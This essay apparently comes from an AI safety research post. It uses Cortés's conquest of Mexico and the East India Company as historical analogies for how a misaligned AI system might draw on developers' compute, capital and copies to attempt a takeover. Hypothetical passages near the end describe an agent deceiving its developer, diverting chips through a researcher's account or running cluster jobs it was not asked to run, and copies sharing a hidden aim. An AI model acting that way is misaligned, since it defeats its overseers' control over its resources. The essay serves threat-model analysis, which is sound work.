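# AI developers and the human economy as a home base for misaligned AI

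## What did a home country give conquerors, and who could give it to an AI system?

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developer and users did not intend and would reject. The developer is the company that trains and runs the system. Researchers who worry about such systems use the word "takeover" to mean AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. There has been no AI takeover to study, so people who argue about whether one could happen often turn to history, especially the early sixteenth century, when small parties of Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires.

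The comparison has a gap, because colonizers had a metropole, a home country that supplied, financed and authorised their ventures, and an AI system has no country. One reply is that it would not need one, because AI developers, and the investors and customers who pay them, already provide most of what a home country did. Judging that reply requires knowing what a metropole did for a conqueror in practice. Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico between 1519 and 1521 is a good test case, partly because people in the AI debate already rely on it and partly because his backers later went to court over it and left records of who had paid for what.

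### Kokotajlo's argument from three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) based his argument on three conquerors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he ruled the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor, took him hostage, and governed through him and later through puppet rulers. In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped his king plan the seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had captured them. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

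In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued that an AI system starting in a laboratory with very little money and few resources could take over without the godlike intelligence or technology it would need to overpower the rest of the world combined. He used the conquistadors as evidence. Their weapons and ships were better than their enemies', though not by a huge margin, and he guessed that they also had more cunning and more experience in diplomacy and strategy. They never had to fight everyone at once. On his account, a military takeover is largely a matter of getting people to obey you. A commander can start small, and each victory brings allies for the next fight.

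He wrote that all three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home". He granted that Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements, and that Afonso got more of them than the others, but nothing close to a whole nation fought these wars, so he counted them as cases of non-state groups conquering states. He also conceded that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro audiences and respect at the start. This is a little at odds with his first remark, because if Spain's name helped them get an audience with the emperor, home contributed something even if it sent no army.

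Kokotajlo said he was no historian and asked for corrections. Readers pressed him on disease, and he added a caveat about times of chaos but withdrew it after reading three long histories. The remark about support from home deserves the same checking.

### What Cortés received, 1519–1521

Cortés sailed from Cuba, a Spanish colony under the governor Diego Velázquez. Expeditions from the island already had an established way of getting what they needed. According to Pinzón Ríos (2020), soldiers bound for Yucatán in 1517 supplied their own capital, goods and weapons. Noticonquista (2019), a history project of Mexico's national university, describes how the next year's expedition used ships from the region and food from the islands. When that expedition returned, Velázquez had ten more ships ready in the harbour at Santiago.

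Counts of Cortés's own party vary. According to Mexica Podcast's *Cortes Expedition Personnel*, Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who served in the party and later wrote its history, counted 508 men, another 100 or so sailors and ships' officers, 11 ships, 16 horses, 32 crossbowmen, 13 musketeers and 14 pieces of artillery. Memórica's *De Cozumel a Cempoala*, a Mexican government page, gives only 400 fighting men and 10 ships. On either count, the people and equipment came from Spanish society in the Caribbean.

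So did the money. Martínez Saldaña (2021), in *Más una cuestión de análisis que de opinión*, reviewed the testimony on who paid. One witness, Francisco de Montejo, put Cortés's spending at more than 5,000 castellanos (about 23 kilograms of gold, by the coin's weight) and credited him and his friends with seven ships. But 2,000 of those castellanos were a loan from Velázquez, who also put in three ships, trade goods worth 1,800 castellanos, over a thousand loads of bread and 300 sides of bacon. Montejo had by then gone over to Cortés, so he had little reason to overstate the governor's contribution. Merchants in Cuba supplied another 4,000 pesos in cash and 4,000 in goods on credit, against Cortés's estate and his encomienda, a grant of indigenous labour. Cortés had also promised two-thirds of his share of the winnings to two officials, the governor's secretary and the island's royal accountant,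 who had pressed Velázquez to make him captain.

King Charles of Spain paid for none of this. Martínez Saldaña quotes Francisco de Aguilar, another member of the expedition, who wrote that Charles had spent nothing on the fleet. Kokotajlo's remark is therefore right about the outfitting of the expedition if "home" means the royal treasury, but wrong if it means the colonists, creditors and officials of Cuba.

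Legal authority was harder to get. Velázquez's instructions of October 1518 let Cortés explore, trade and look for captives, but barred him from conquest and settlement, according to another Noticonquista (2019) article. Elliott (1986) explains in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V* that Velázquez could not grant the right to settle because he was still waiting for the Crown to give it to him. Cortés did get a clause into the instructions that let him, in unforeseen emergencies, do whatever best served God and the Crown.

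In Elliott's account, Cortés used Castilian law to escape the authority of the governor, Velázquez, while on the Mexican coast in the summer of 1519. A medieval Castilian code allowed the good men of the land to demand that laws be set aside. Cortés's soldiers declared themselves a town, Villa Rica de Vera Cruz, and chose a council. The council treated Velázquez's instructions, and the authority they had given Cortés, as lapsed. Then, acting in the name of the Crown, it appointed Cortés chief justice and captain of the royal army, so that he formally answered only to the king. In July he sent two envoys to Spain with the council's letter, the treasure he had received from Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, and the royal fifth of the booty.

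Cortés's father then took charge of his defence in Castile, while the governor's chaplain argued the other side with the backing of Juan Rodríguez de Fonseca, the bishop with the most influence over the affairs of the Indies (Martínez Martínez 2021). In the spring of 1520 the emperor put off a decision but refused to declare Cortés a rebel. Full approval came only on 15 October 1522, some fourteen months after the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen, when a decree made Cortés governor of New Spain. During the fighting, Cortés had a legal argument and a family at court to press it, but no legal right, and Elliott calls him "technically a traitor" while the envoys' errand was undecided.

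Meanwhile Velázquez, the governor, raised and paid for an army to arrest Cortés. Brokmann (2020), in *La expedición de Pánfilo de Narváez y la Batalla de Cempoala*, puts it at 600 to 800 Spaniards, with about 80 horses and 10 or 12 guns, in 19 ships, six of which sank in storms. Martínez Martínez (2020), in *La derrota de Narváez y la incorporación de sus hombres*, notes that some sources put the force as high as 1,400. Cortés marched to the coast with 266 Spanish soldiers, attacked in heavy rain on 27 May 1520 and captured the commander, Pánfilo de Narváez. According to Martínez Martínez, Cortés then had the beaten men swear obedience to him as captain general and chief justice, handed out jewels and talked up the riches inland. At his next muster he had 500 foot soldiers and 70 horsemen. He also got the ships' wine, flour, bacon and cassava bread, along with their sails, rigging and rudders.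 Brokmann judges that Cortés would never otherwise have received reinforcements on this scale. One chronicler says that 1,000 castellanos Velázquez had put into Cortés's original fleet were really Narváez's money.

Five weeks later Cortés lost most of his gains. The people of Tenochtitlan rebelled, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled the city with heavy losses. A mailing-list post, *How numerous were Cortes's forces and how diseased the Mexicans?*, quotes Díaz's recollection that they had no cannon or powder left. According to the same post, several ships then arrived at Veracruz because a misinformed Spaniard thought the country was at peace and planned to start a colony, and Cortés took over their soldiers, arms and supplies. A mailing list is weak evidence, but Cortés's later count of his forces is consistent with this resupply. Before the siege of 1521, he counted 86 horsemen,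 118 crossbowmen and gunners, more than 700 foot soldiers, 18 guns and ten quintals of powder, as reproduced in Ríos Saloma (2021).

That is over 900 men, compared with the 600 or so, including sailors, that Díaz counted at the outset. Even if every man and horse in the first party had survived, about 300 of the besiegers and 70 of their horses must have arrived on later ships. The true numbers were surely much larger.

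Kokotajlo was right that the Spanish state did not fight this war, and his essay does mention the men Cortés absorbed. But his further remark that the conquerors were cut off from resupply is wrong, at least for Mexico, according to the historical record. Little of the later supply was meant for Cortés, and the largest delivery came from a man who wanted him arrested. A home country can supply a venture that its own officials are trying to stop, as long as its people and goods keep coming within the venture's reach.

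In his essay, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and he takes this as a sign that strategic and diplomatic skill accounted for the difference. But those warriors would also have lacked creditors in Cuba, ships arriving at Veracruz, and any standing with the king of Spain or with Narváez's soldiers. The thought experiment removes the home country's support as well as the skill, so we can't use it to tell which mattered more.

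There is more support for his guess about the claim to represent a large state. The king's name plainly mattered among Spaniards, since Cortés's authority over his own men and then over Narváez's rested on it. There is some evidence that it affected Mexicans too. Brokmann writes that when Narváez landed with what looked like the backing of the authorities, Moctezuma's attitude to Cortés changed and the indigenous allies began to doubt. Narváez's superior numbers may explain part of that.

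### Five things a metropole supplies

Cortés drew five kinds of support from Spain and its colony in Cuba, and each has a possible counterpart for an AI system.

| Support | What Cortés had | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| People | Soldiers and sailors from Cuba, then Narváez's men and later arrivals | Copies of the model |
| Equipment | Ships, horses, guns, powder, food | Compute |
| Capital | Loans, shares and trade goods from the governor, officials and merchants | Investment in AI developers |
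| Legal cover | The captain's commission, the Veracruz council, the decree of 1522 | The developer's corporate status, contracts and licences |
| Legitimacy | The claim to act for the king | Public acceptance of AI systems |

A developer can run many copies, or running instances, of the same trained model at once, which takes compute (chips and running time). In Mexico, soldiers and equipment were separate problems, since a man without a horse or a gun could still fight with a sword. For AI they are nearly the same problem, because a copy exists only while somebody's hardware runs it. New copies can therefore be added very quickly and lost very easily.

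Cortés had to keep his men loyal with gold and speeches, and he put two of them to death for plotting with the governor's friends. It is an open question whether copies of a misaligned AI system would be any more loyal to each other. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to coordinate well, but the conquistadors' history is evidence only that men can conquer despite quarrelling among themselves.

Legal cover means the contracts, licences and corporate status that make an act lawful or hard to challenge. The parallel here is loose because Cortés held his offices himself, whereas an AI system would work under rights that belong to a company. A closer parallel is Cortés when he left Cuba, under a commission that Velázquez had given him for a narrower purpose. Chartered companies, the private trading firms to which states later gave monopolies and some powers of government, had much firmer legal authority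 than Cortés had then.

Legitimacy is people's readiness to accept someone's authority as rightful, whether or not the law supports it. Cortés had considerable legitimacy among his soldiers while his legal position was still hopeless. An AI system that people are used to having in their offices and relying on for advice would also have some legitimacy, even though nobody has formally pledged loyalty to it.

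### The objection that AI has no home society

A sceptic can accept everything in the table and still reject the comparison. Cortés belonged to a people who had raised him, shared his language, religion and law, and stood to gain if he won. When his case came before the emperor, his father was there to plead it, and a cousin who was a royal official acted as his lawyer. Even the Spaniards who tried to arrest him were willing, after he beat them, to join him against the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan. On the sceptic's view, an AI system has no population of its own that will send more like it, no relatives at court, and nobody who would grow rich by its victory over humans. Humans built it and run it. The labels "copies" and "investment" obscure the main fact that everything in the right-hand column belongs to the humans it would be trying to defeat.

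Some sceptics go further and say that AI systems have no aims and produce nothing until a person prompts them. That is a different objection, since it denies that a misaligned system could exist. The objection about home society is more interesting because it would still matter if such a system could exist.

Cortés's suppliers mostly acted for gain rather than out of kinship. The merchants lent against security. The secretary and the accountant wanted two-thirds of his takings, and the emperor, who had spent nothing, accepted a fifth of the booty. Velázquez supplied ships and bread for a trading voyage, but Cortés used them for a conquest that Velázquez had forbidden. The suppliers did not need to share Cortés's real plan, only to expect a return from the plan they believed in. A developer that runs more copies of a model because customers pay for them is in a similar position, as is an investor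 who pays for more chips. If a system's aims differed from what these people thought they were buying, they would still supply it, at least until somebody noticed.

I think that answers the part of the objection about kinship.

An AI system attempting a takeover would still be relying on supplies that belong to the society it was targeting. Cortés got his supplies from Spain and Cuba, which he was not trying to conquer.

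This changes the suppliers' incentives. The Spanish Crown could forgive Cortés because his disobedience did it no harm and brought it an empire. Elliott stresses how much Cortés had counted on enough gold and new subjects to make his original offence look small. Humans who discovered that an AI system meant to take control from them would have no such reason to forgive it. Distance also protected Cortés. His envoys needed seven months to reach the emperor, and the governor's army took most of a year to reach Cortés, whereas a developer can in principle switch off hardware in its own building the same day.

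For part of the campaign Cortés did live off his target. From November 1519 his men occupied palaces in Tenochtitlan, where they depended completely on the people of the city (Brokmann 2020, *Situación militar de Cortés en vísperas de la expedición*). This lasted about seven months and ended with the Spaniards besieged and routed. Cortés recovered because indigenous allies took his men in and ships kept landing at Veracruz. An AI system that drew everything from the society it turned against would have no such refuge unless it had first acquired an independent base, meaning hardware, power and property that it could keep using after humans withdrew their support.

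## How did chartered companies use their home states and escape their control?

Cortés conquered Mexico under a commission that ruled out conquest, and the emperor made his position lawful only afterwards. Eighty years later, English and Dutch merchants bound for Asia got permission in advance. Elizabeth I gave the English East India Company its charter on 31 December 1600, and the Dutch republic chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Each company eventually ruled more people than lived in its home country.

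The English company (the Company) is the better case for judging how long an agent can depend on a home state while doing what that state has forbidden, because it lasted 274 years and its minutes survive. It also had trouble controlling its own employees, much as Britain had trouble controlling it.

### What a charter granted

A charter was a grant from a monarch or legislature that gave a group of investors a monopoly of trade in certain goods across part of the world. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, explain that people who risked their own money wanted a reward, and a monopoly was the cheapest one a ruler could offer. Companies could also found colonies, run courts, mint coins, collect taxes, keep armies and fleets, and make war and treaties with rulers outside Europe. Phillips and Sharman call such a body a company-state,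 a firm that private investors owned and ran for profit but that held powers people now associate with governments.

The companies were also financed in a new way. Merchants had usually pooled their capital for one voyage at a time, and each was liable for its debts with everything he owned. The Dutch company from 1602, and the English one from 1657, had permanent capital, limited liability and professional managers, so they could lose a fleet and send another. The Dutch company spent much of its capital on fighting. In the seventeenth century it had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas, and it took Malacca, Ceylon and the Spice Islands from the Portuguese. One of its early governors-general wrote that neither trade nor war could be kept up without the other.

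The English company gained its powers gradually through successive charters, which Srivastava (2022) traces in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. From 1600 it could make laws and punish offenders, as long as its laws did not conflict with England's, and could wage war using the Crown's ships. In 1661 it gained the right to raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. The Crown handed over Bombay in 1669, in the first of its charters to mention sovereignty, and from 1677 the company could mint its own money.

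### Why rulers gave these powers away

In 1600 no northern European government could have run an empire in Asia by itself. Phillips and Sharman point out that rulers lacked the money, troops and officials to project power overseas, and often struggled to govern at home. England had no permanent public debt until 1694. Spain had dealt with this problem by licensing men like Cortés, who funded their own expeditions. But the Spanish and Portuguese crowns treated such men as a stopgap, whereas the English and the Dutch let their companies govern for centuries.

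A ruler who delegates power faces the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of making someone who acts for you serve your aims when you cannot watch everything they do. Distance made this much worse, because sending a letter to India and getting a reply took about ten months. Srivastava notes that in that time, the men there could start a major war and agree peace terms.

Phillips and Sharman argue that companies controlled their distant agents better than kings did. Portuguese officials in Asia served three-year terms with no stake in the king's revenue, and many diverted it to themselves. The English East India Company let its employees buy shares and do some private trading, which gave them a reason to want the company to prosper. The Hudson's Bay Company, which Charles II chartered in 1670 for the fur trade, paid bonuses, checked accounts, searched its supply ships and opened its employees'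 private letters. Even so, its managers in London told their agents in North America that they were too far away to judge and would have to leave the trade to the agents' discretion.

The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to copy the chartered company model without giving up control, and they failed. French kings promised investors a monopoly, secure capital and a say in management, and broke every promise. Shares in their companies were so unattractive that nobles could settle fines by buying them. In practice, a ruler who wanted private money for an empire had to give investors real independence, which later made the company hard to restrain.

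### What the Company still needed from Britain

The Company's directors wanted as little to do with the English government as possible. In 1689 they wrote to Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India". They told their men to take grants from the Mughal emperor, who then ruled most of India, in the Company's name only, not the English nation's. According to Srivastava, the directors did this to keep English authority out.

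Chartered companies readily used their home states' authority when it suited them. In 1682 the merchant Thomas Sandys prepared to trade in Asia without a licence. The East India Company had the Admiralty stop his ship on the Thames and then sued him. The Company won and kept its monopoly, but the court based its decision on the king's sole power over trade, war and peace, which made the Crown the source of that monopoly.

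In the 1750s, when France was a serious rival in India, the East India Company also came to need the British state's military help. Britain sent a naval squadron and a regiment of regular infantry in 1754. Two years later Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Royal warships under Admiral Charles Watson carried troops north under Robert Clive, the Company's commander, and helped him retake the town in January 1757. That June Clive defeated the nawab at Plassey, and the Company became the real power in Bengal. Crown and Company troops went on fighting the French until 1763. When the British had to divide the spoils in 1757, the Crown's law officers implied that, legally, two wars were going on at once.

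Britain helped the Company but gained little control over it. In 1769 the government asked the Company to give the commander of a royal ship going to India a vote in its councils there. The directors refused, and let him take part only in discussions of war and peace that involved the king's own forces.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. These taxes, along with Indian bankers and soldiers, gave it a base of its own outside Britain. Parliament began to ask whether the revenue belonged to the nation. The Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year, and in return the government dropped its claim for the time being.

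Within a few years the Company couldn't pay. Srivastava blames corruption, the cost of wars, and Dutch smugglers who had taken over its tea trade in America. In June 1772 a London bank failed and set off a credit panic. The Bank of England would not lend the Company as much as it needed, so the Company turned to the government, which lent it about £1.4 million in 1773 (Srivastava gives £1.5 million).

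The Company had borrowed from the government before without accepting any oversight. This time the loan came with the Regulating Act, which put a governor-general at the head of the Company's government in Bengal and set up a royal court in Calcutta. The directors said at one point that they would rather refuse the loan than agree to the terms, but they took it. Lord North, the prime minister, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the Company's monopoly alone because it was the main way Indian wealth reached Britain.

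In the sixteen years after Plassey, the Company conquered and began to tax a country with twice England's population. Parliament did little in that time beyond asking for a share of the proceeds, and imposed oversight when the Company ran out of cash.

### Captains who traded for themselves

The directors in London had trouble controlling their employees, much as Parliament had trouble controlling the directors. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) examines one group of employees, the captains of the Company's ships.

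Until about 1680 the Company traded between Asian ports on its own account, buying cotton in Surat, for example, to sell in Batavia (now Jakarta). It then stopped and told its captains to sail out, load and come straight home. But captains still had cargo space for private goods on trips between Asian ports, so they could make money by staying in Asia. Erikson told Columbia Magazine that captains were already trading for themselves by 1620, and that the Company dismissed and fined those it caught.

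Erikson and Bearman used catalogues of the Company's logs, journals and officers' careers to map 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833, port by port. Captains did not record that they were misusing their ships, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They excluded ships that only shuttled between two ports, since the Company sometimes hired out ships for that. Between 1680 and 1764, 288 of 1,070 voyages (about 27 per cent) met this definition.

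Some of these captains may have been unlucky or incompetent rather than dishonest. To check, Erikson and Bearman looked at the captains' experience, because a man trading on his own account needed to know the local officials and customs. Private trade accounted for 27 of the 41 voyages whose captain already knew four or more of the regions on his route, but only 66 of the 367 whose captain knew one. The rate was higher among captains who knew none, at 79 of 303, probably because beginners tend to miss the sailing season. The measure therefore includes some innocent delays, but it is hard to see why the most experienced captains would have been delayed most often unless they had a reason to stay.

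They then treated the ports as a network, with each trip as a link, and removed the private traders' trips. In the periods starting in 1712, 1720 and 1728, this split the network into two unconnected parts. Removing an equal number of other voyages to the same destinations did less damage in every period. Simulations with 100 random networks for each period gave a similar result. The captains' disobedience had linked Asian markets that the Company's official voyages left separate.

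Erikson and Bearman conclude that this helped the English overtake the Dutch, whose company tried to control its people more tightly from Batavia and missed new markets, including direct trade with China. The network data can't prove this, because well-connected ports aren't necessarily profitable. The practice did cost the English directors money, since they leased most of their ships and paid the owners for delays. These charges may have come to as much as 36 per cent of profits in some seasons.

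Phillips and Sharman present private trading as a clever way of aligning employees' interests with the Company's, and Erikson (2014), in *Between monopoly and free trade*, credits the Company's success to the freedom it gave employees to trade for themselves. In the earlier study, Erikson and Bearman thought it unlikely that the directors had planned the captains' detours. In its letters, the Company often demanded speed and complained about late ships, and it offered bonuses to punctual captains. It also required oaths and money bonds against private trade. Edward Barlow, a first mate who wrote scornfully about those oaths in 1682, later became a captain and a private trader.

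The two views are fairly compatible. The Company permitted some private trade because it paid badly and lost 15 to 20 per cent of its men in a typical sailing season. This permission gave captains a motive and cover for doing far more than it allowed. From about 1660 the directors tried to stop them, but they succeeded only in the late eighteenth century, when the conquest of Bengal had given the Company more resources and new competitors had made the trade less profitable.

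The captains could work against the Company's orders while still in its service. They needed its ships for their private trade, which ran along the edges of its official routes. Erikson and Bearman compare the Company's own trade to trees and the captains to spiders spinning webs between them.

### How a privilege became a right

Captains wanted money, but some of the Company's men in Bengal, and eventually its directors, also began to claim authority. Srivastava collected the records of all 16,740 meetings that the Company's directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795, and studied how they talked about the source of their power. Since "sovereignty" was not yet a settled term, she mostly followed what they said about their "rights". She also counted how often the subject was on the directors' agenda from 1750 to 1775. It came up most around peace agreements with European rivals,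 after the tax grant of 1765, and above all in 1773, when Parliament was preparing the Regulating Act.

She finds that the Company first treated its powers as a privilege delegated by the Crown and Parliament, but came to treat them as its own by right after conquering Bengal. It appealed to its "rights, privileges, and inheritances" when it petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, but spoke only of rights in its petitions against North's plans. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" with an army of fifty thousand, and did not mention that anyone had delegated this power to them. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, later went further and argued that the Company's rights over Benares, a territory on the Ganges, came from Mughal law and custom, not from an Act of Parliament.

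Srivastava attributes this to war, and especially to the peacemaking after it. To settle terms with the French, the Dutch or an Indian ruler, the Company's negotiators had to state what they were entitled to. They did this for decades, far from anyone who might correct them, and came to believe what they said.

People who had exercised a delegated power for long enough, with little supervision, seem to have stopped thinking of it as delegated. The evidence for this is better for the men in India than for the directors in London, because Clive's and Hastings's statements are much plainer. A lawyer might drop the word "privileges" from a petition for tactical reasons, and the directors were still appealing to the law of the land and the public faith of the nation. They had also talked of becoming a nation in India as early as 1689, so the change was less sudden than a before-and-after account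 suggests. The court that ruled against Sandys had cited the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius for the idea that long possession eventually gives a right.

### The recovery of control, 1773–1858

Parliament took the Company's powers back in steps.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it money and put a governor-general over Bengal | Its monopoly and its territories |
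| 1784 | Created a board of six commissioners to supervise it and declared against further conquest | Its trade and the daily running of its territories |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India and affirmed the Crown's sovereignty there | The government of India, and the monopoly of the China and tea trades |
| 1833 | Ended its trade altogether | The administration of India |
| 1858 | Transferred India to the Crown | A legal existence until 1874 |

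This was less orderly than the table suggests. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Hastings for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, because he was gaining ground in a war against the Marathas, a powerful group of Indian states, and they thought it a bad moment to lose him. After the 1784 Act, the directors were supposed to cut unnecessary posts in India. They admitted that they often could not tell from London what a post was worth, and left the details to Hastings.

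Hastings resigned and returned to Britain in 1785. The House of Commons impeached him, and Edmund Burke, who had once defended the Company, argued at the trial that no country had ever meant to delegate absolute power. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, seven years after the trial opened. Burke had expected the acquittal because the Company had friends in Parliament.

The ban on conquest was less effective. Under the 1784 Act, the governor-general could not start a war without orders from London unless an enemy had already attacked or was preparing to. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, stretched this exception much as Cortés had stretched a similar emergency clause. He cited the ruler of Mysore's dealings with the French to justify conquering Mysore in 1799. He took the Carnatic and about half of Awadh in 1801, then fought the Marathas and captured Delhi in 1803. The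 directors complained about the expense, but ministers who feared the French were more sympathetic. Britain recalled him in 1805 and kept most of the territory he had taken.

Wellesley therefore did not simply escape control. He answered to two authorities that disagreed, and he could usually find one that approved. Either way, the ban did not stop the conquest. William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books on the Company, dates its conquest of the subcontinent to the years from 1756 to 1803. By that dating, the last nineteen years of the conquest came after Parliament had declared against it.

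The recovery took so long partly because the people in charge of it were profiting from the Company. According to a Dalrymple essay quoted by Common Dreams, about 40 per cent of members of Parliament held Company shares, and more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point.

Scholars differ over what finally turned the state against company rule. Srivastava stresses the English company's claim to hold power in its own right, which politicians could not accept from a body based in London. Phillips and Sharman put more weight on money and state capacity. In their account, running large territories and fighting constant wars cost more than trade could bring in, while European governments learned to tax, administer and fight at long distance and no longer needed a company to do this. The Dutch company was bankrupt by 1800, and the Dutch state took over its territories after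 the Napoleonic Wars. The English company's finances fit this account well, since it first accepted oversight in 1773 in return for a loan it desperately needed. But principle mattered too. That same year, Parliament resolved that the company's military and civil powers belonged by right to the state.

Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled in 1857, and the rebellion spread across northern India. The next year, the Crown took over the government of India from the Company, 85 years after the Regulating Act and 101 years after Plassey.

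Britain needed most of a century to take control of the Company, even though it had strong advantages throughout. The Company's headquarters, directors and shareholders were in London, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. At its peak the Company's army had more than 200,000 men, twice as many as Britain's own, but the Company never used it against Britain.

### Comparing AI companies, or AI systems, to the East India Company

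People now often compare technology companies to the East India Company, as the political scientist Allison Stanger did in her 2025 essay *The AI Raj*. According to the summary in StratNews Global's *India’s Second Colonization*, she argues that AI and other technology firms are taking over government functions in information through content algorithms, in infrastructure through satellites and undersea cables, and in money through privately issued digital currencies. In this account, governments pass laws only after they have come to depend on the firms.

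Dalrymple made his case in a New York Times essay in August 2026, which DT Next also ran as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. He compares the Company, which had about three-quarters of the shipping between Europe and Asia in the 1820s, with SpaceX, which has a similar share of what people launch into orbit. He grants that technology firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. He concludes that "states can master corporations" if governments have the nerve.

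Stanger and Dalrymple disagree about which powers the Company had under its charter of 1600. Stanger writes, in a passage reposted in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, that the charter only let it set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commerce. Dalrymple writes that it could found colonies and wage war from the start. On Srivastava's reading of the charters, the Company could make war from 1600 but could not raise its own forces until 1661. The disagreement matters a little for the comparison with AI, because Stanger's version makes the Company's power look like a breach of its original terms, when the Crown had granted much of that power by 1677.

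Both writers compare the AI developer to the Company and warn that it could outgrow the state. A misaligned AI system, however, would work inside the developer, as Clive, Hastings and the captains worked inside the Company, and it could deceive even a developer that obeyed every law. Dalrymple's remedy would not be enough in that case, because a government could have complete control of a developer that did not control its own systems. Parliament's hold over the directors likewise did not give it a hold over Hastings.

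Several of the Company's problems with its employees could also arise with AI systems. The captains traded privately under cover of permissions the Company had given them for its own reasons. An AI agent, meaning a model that can carry out many steps with tools, would also begin with access that somebody had deliberately granted. The directors relied on employees for most of what they knew about Asia, and even market reports travelled home in the captains' own ships. A developer that asks AI systems to summarise or check other AI systems' work is in a similar position. The directors also kept Hastings because he was winning a war for them, and his good results made them more tolerant while his power was growing.

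An AI system in its developer's own building would lack the distance that protected the Company's employees and, before them, Cortés, but its speed partly makes up for that. An AI agent can take many steps between human checks, so its developer may still learn about a decision too late to reverse it.

The captains also disobeyed individually, each for his own profit, and most voyages in the critical period do not look like private trade. Copies of one AI model might share a hidden aim. That would make them more dangerous together than a few hundred greedy captains, but also easier to deal with once someone discovered the aim, since catching one copy would be evidence about the others.

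The biggest difference is what the employees wanted. Clive and Hastings meant to go home rich and respected, and both did go home, where Parliament could investigate them. Neither had any reason to want Britain to fall, whereas an AI system attempting a takeover would be working against its own suppliers. In the early 1800s, Srivastava notes, Parliament complained that such a company would endanger "the stability of the state" if its wealth were not so far away. Britain could take 85 years to bring the Company under control because the soldiers and the revenue were in India. The computers that run AI systems, however, are mostly in the same countries as the people who would have to switch them off.

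## How much compute, money and copying do AI systems already receive?

Most of the large AI data centres in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are in the United States. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on such sites, but AI agents never handle most of that money, so the total overstates what a misaligned AI system would have to work with.

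Suppose a developer pays ten billion dollars for a data centre and assigns an agent 64 of the chips for an afternoon to run an experiment. The developer also lets the agent log in with a researcher's account that could reserve a thousand chips. The ten billion dollars is what humans spent on AI, but the agent was assigned only the 64 chips. It could redirect anywhere from none to a thousand chips to some purpose of its own, depending on the limits on the account and how soon somebody checks their use.

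The East India Company's captains had the same kind of latitude with the ships assigned to them, which some also used for private trade.

### Compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was at New Carlisle, a site it lists under Amazon and Claude's developer, Anthropic. The computing hardware there could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. The next largest were Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, at 824. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

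These figures are outside estimates that Epoch AI makes from satellite images, permits and company statements, sometimes inferring a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. They measure how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors of that size would not obscure the growth, because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

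AI companies often run their models on chips that another company owns. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. Anthropic also has large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and several smaller suppliers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A copy of Claude may therefore depend on one company for its chips and power, on Anthropic for the model, and on a customer for its task and budget.

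The leading developers don't have most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of the group's publications, lists a May 2026 newsletter titled "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)". Another newsletter from that month reports that demand for tokens, the words and fragments of words that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. A shortage probably makes large diversions of compute harder to hide, because somebody else is waiting for every chip an agent misuses.

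An agent uses compute whenever it runs, because a server has to generate each token. It can also use compute through its tools. For example, a researcher who wants an agent to test a training method may let it submit jobs to a cluster. The cluster then runs whatever program the agent submits until the job finishes, the job reaches its limit or a person cancels it. An agent with this access could run a program it wasn't asked to run. To use chips on another account, it would need that account's password or a security flaw to exploit.

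### Copies

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most useful public count of agents inside a developer. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The count excludes Anthropic's other platforms and all of its customers' agents. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that autumn gives an idea of what the internal agents do, stating that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September.

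The number of agents is a poor measure of what they control, because an agent that corrects spelling counts the same as one that launches training runs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose better statistics, including capital's share of spending on AI research, which is roughly the part spent on things like compute rather than wages. That share would show how far developers were replacing staff with machines, but not which machines an agent could use for another purpose.

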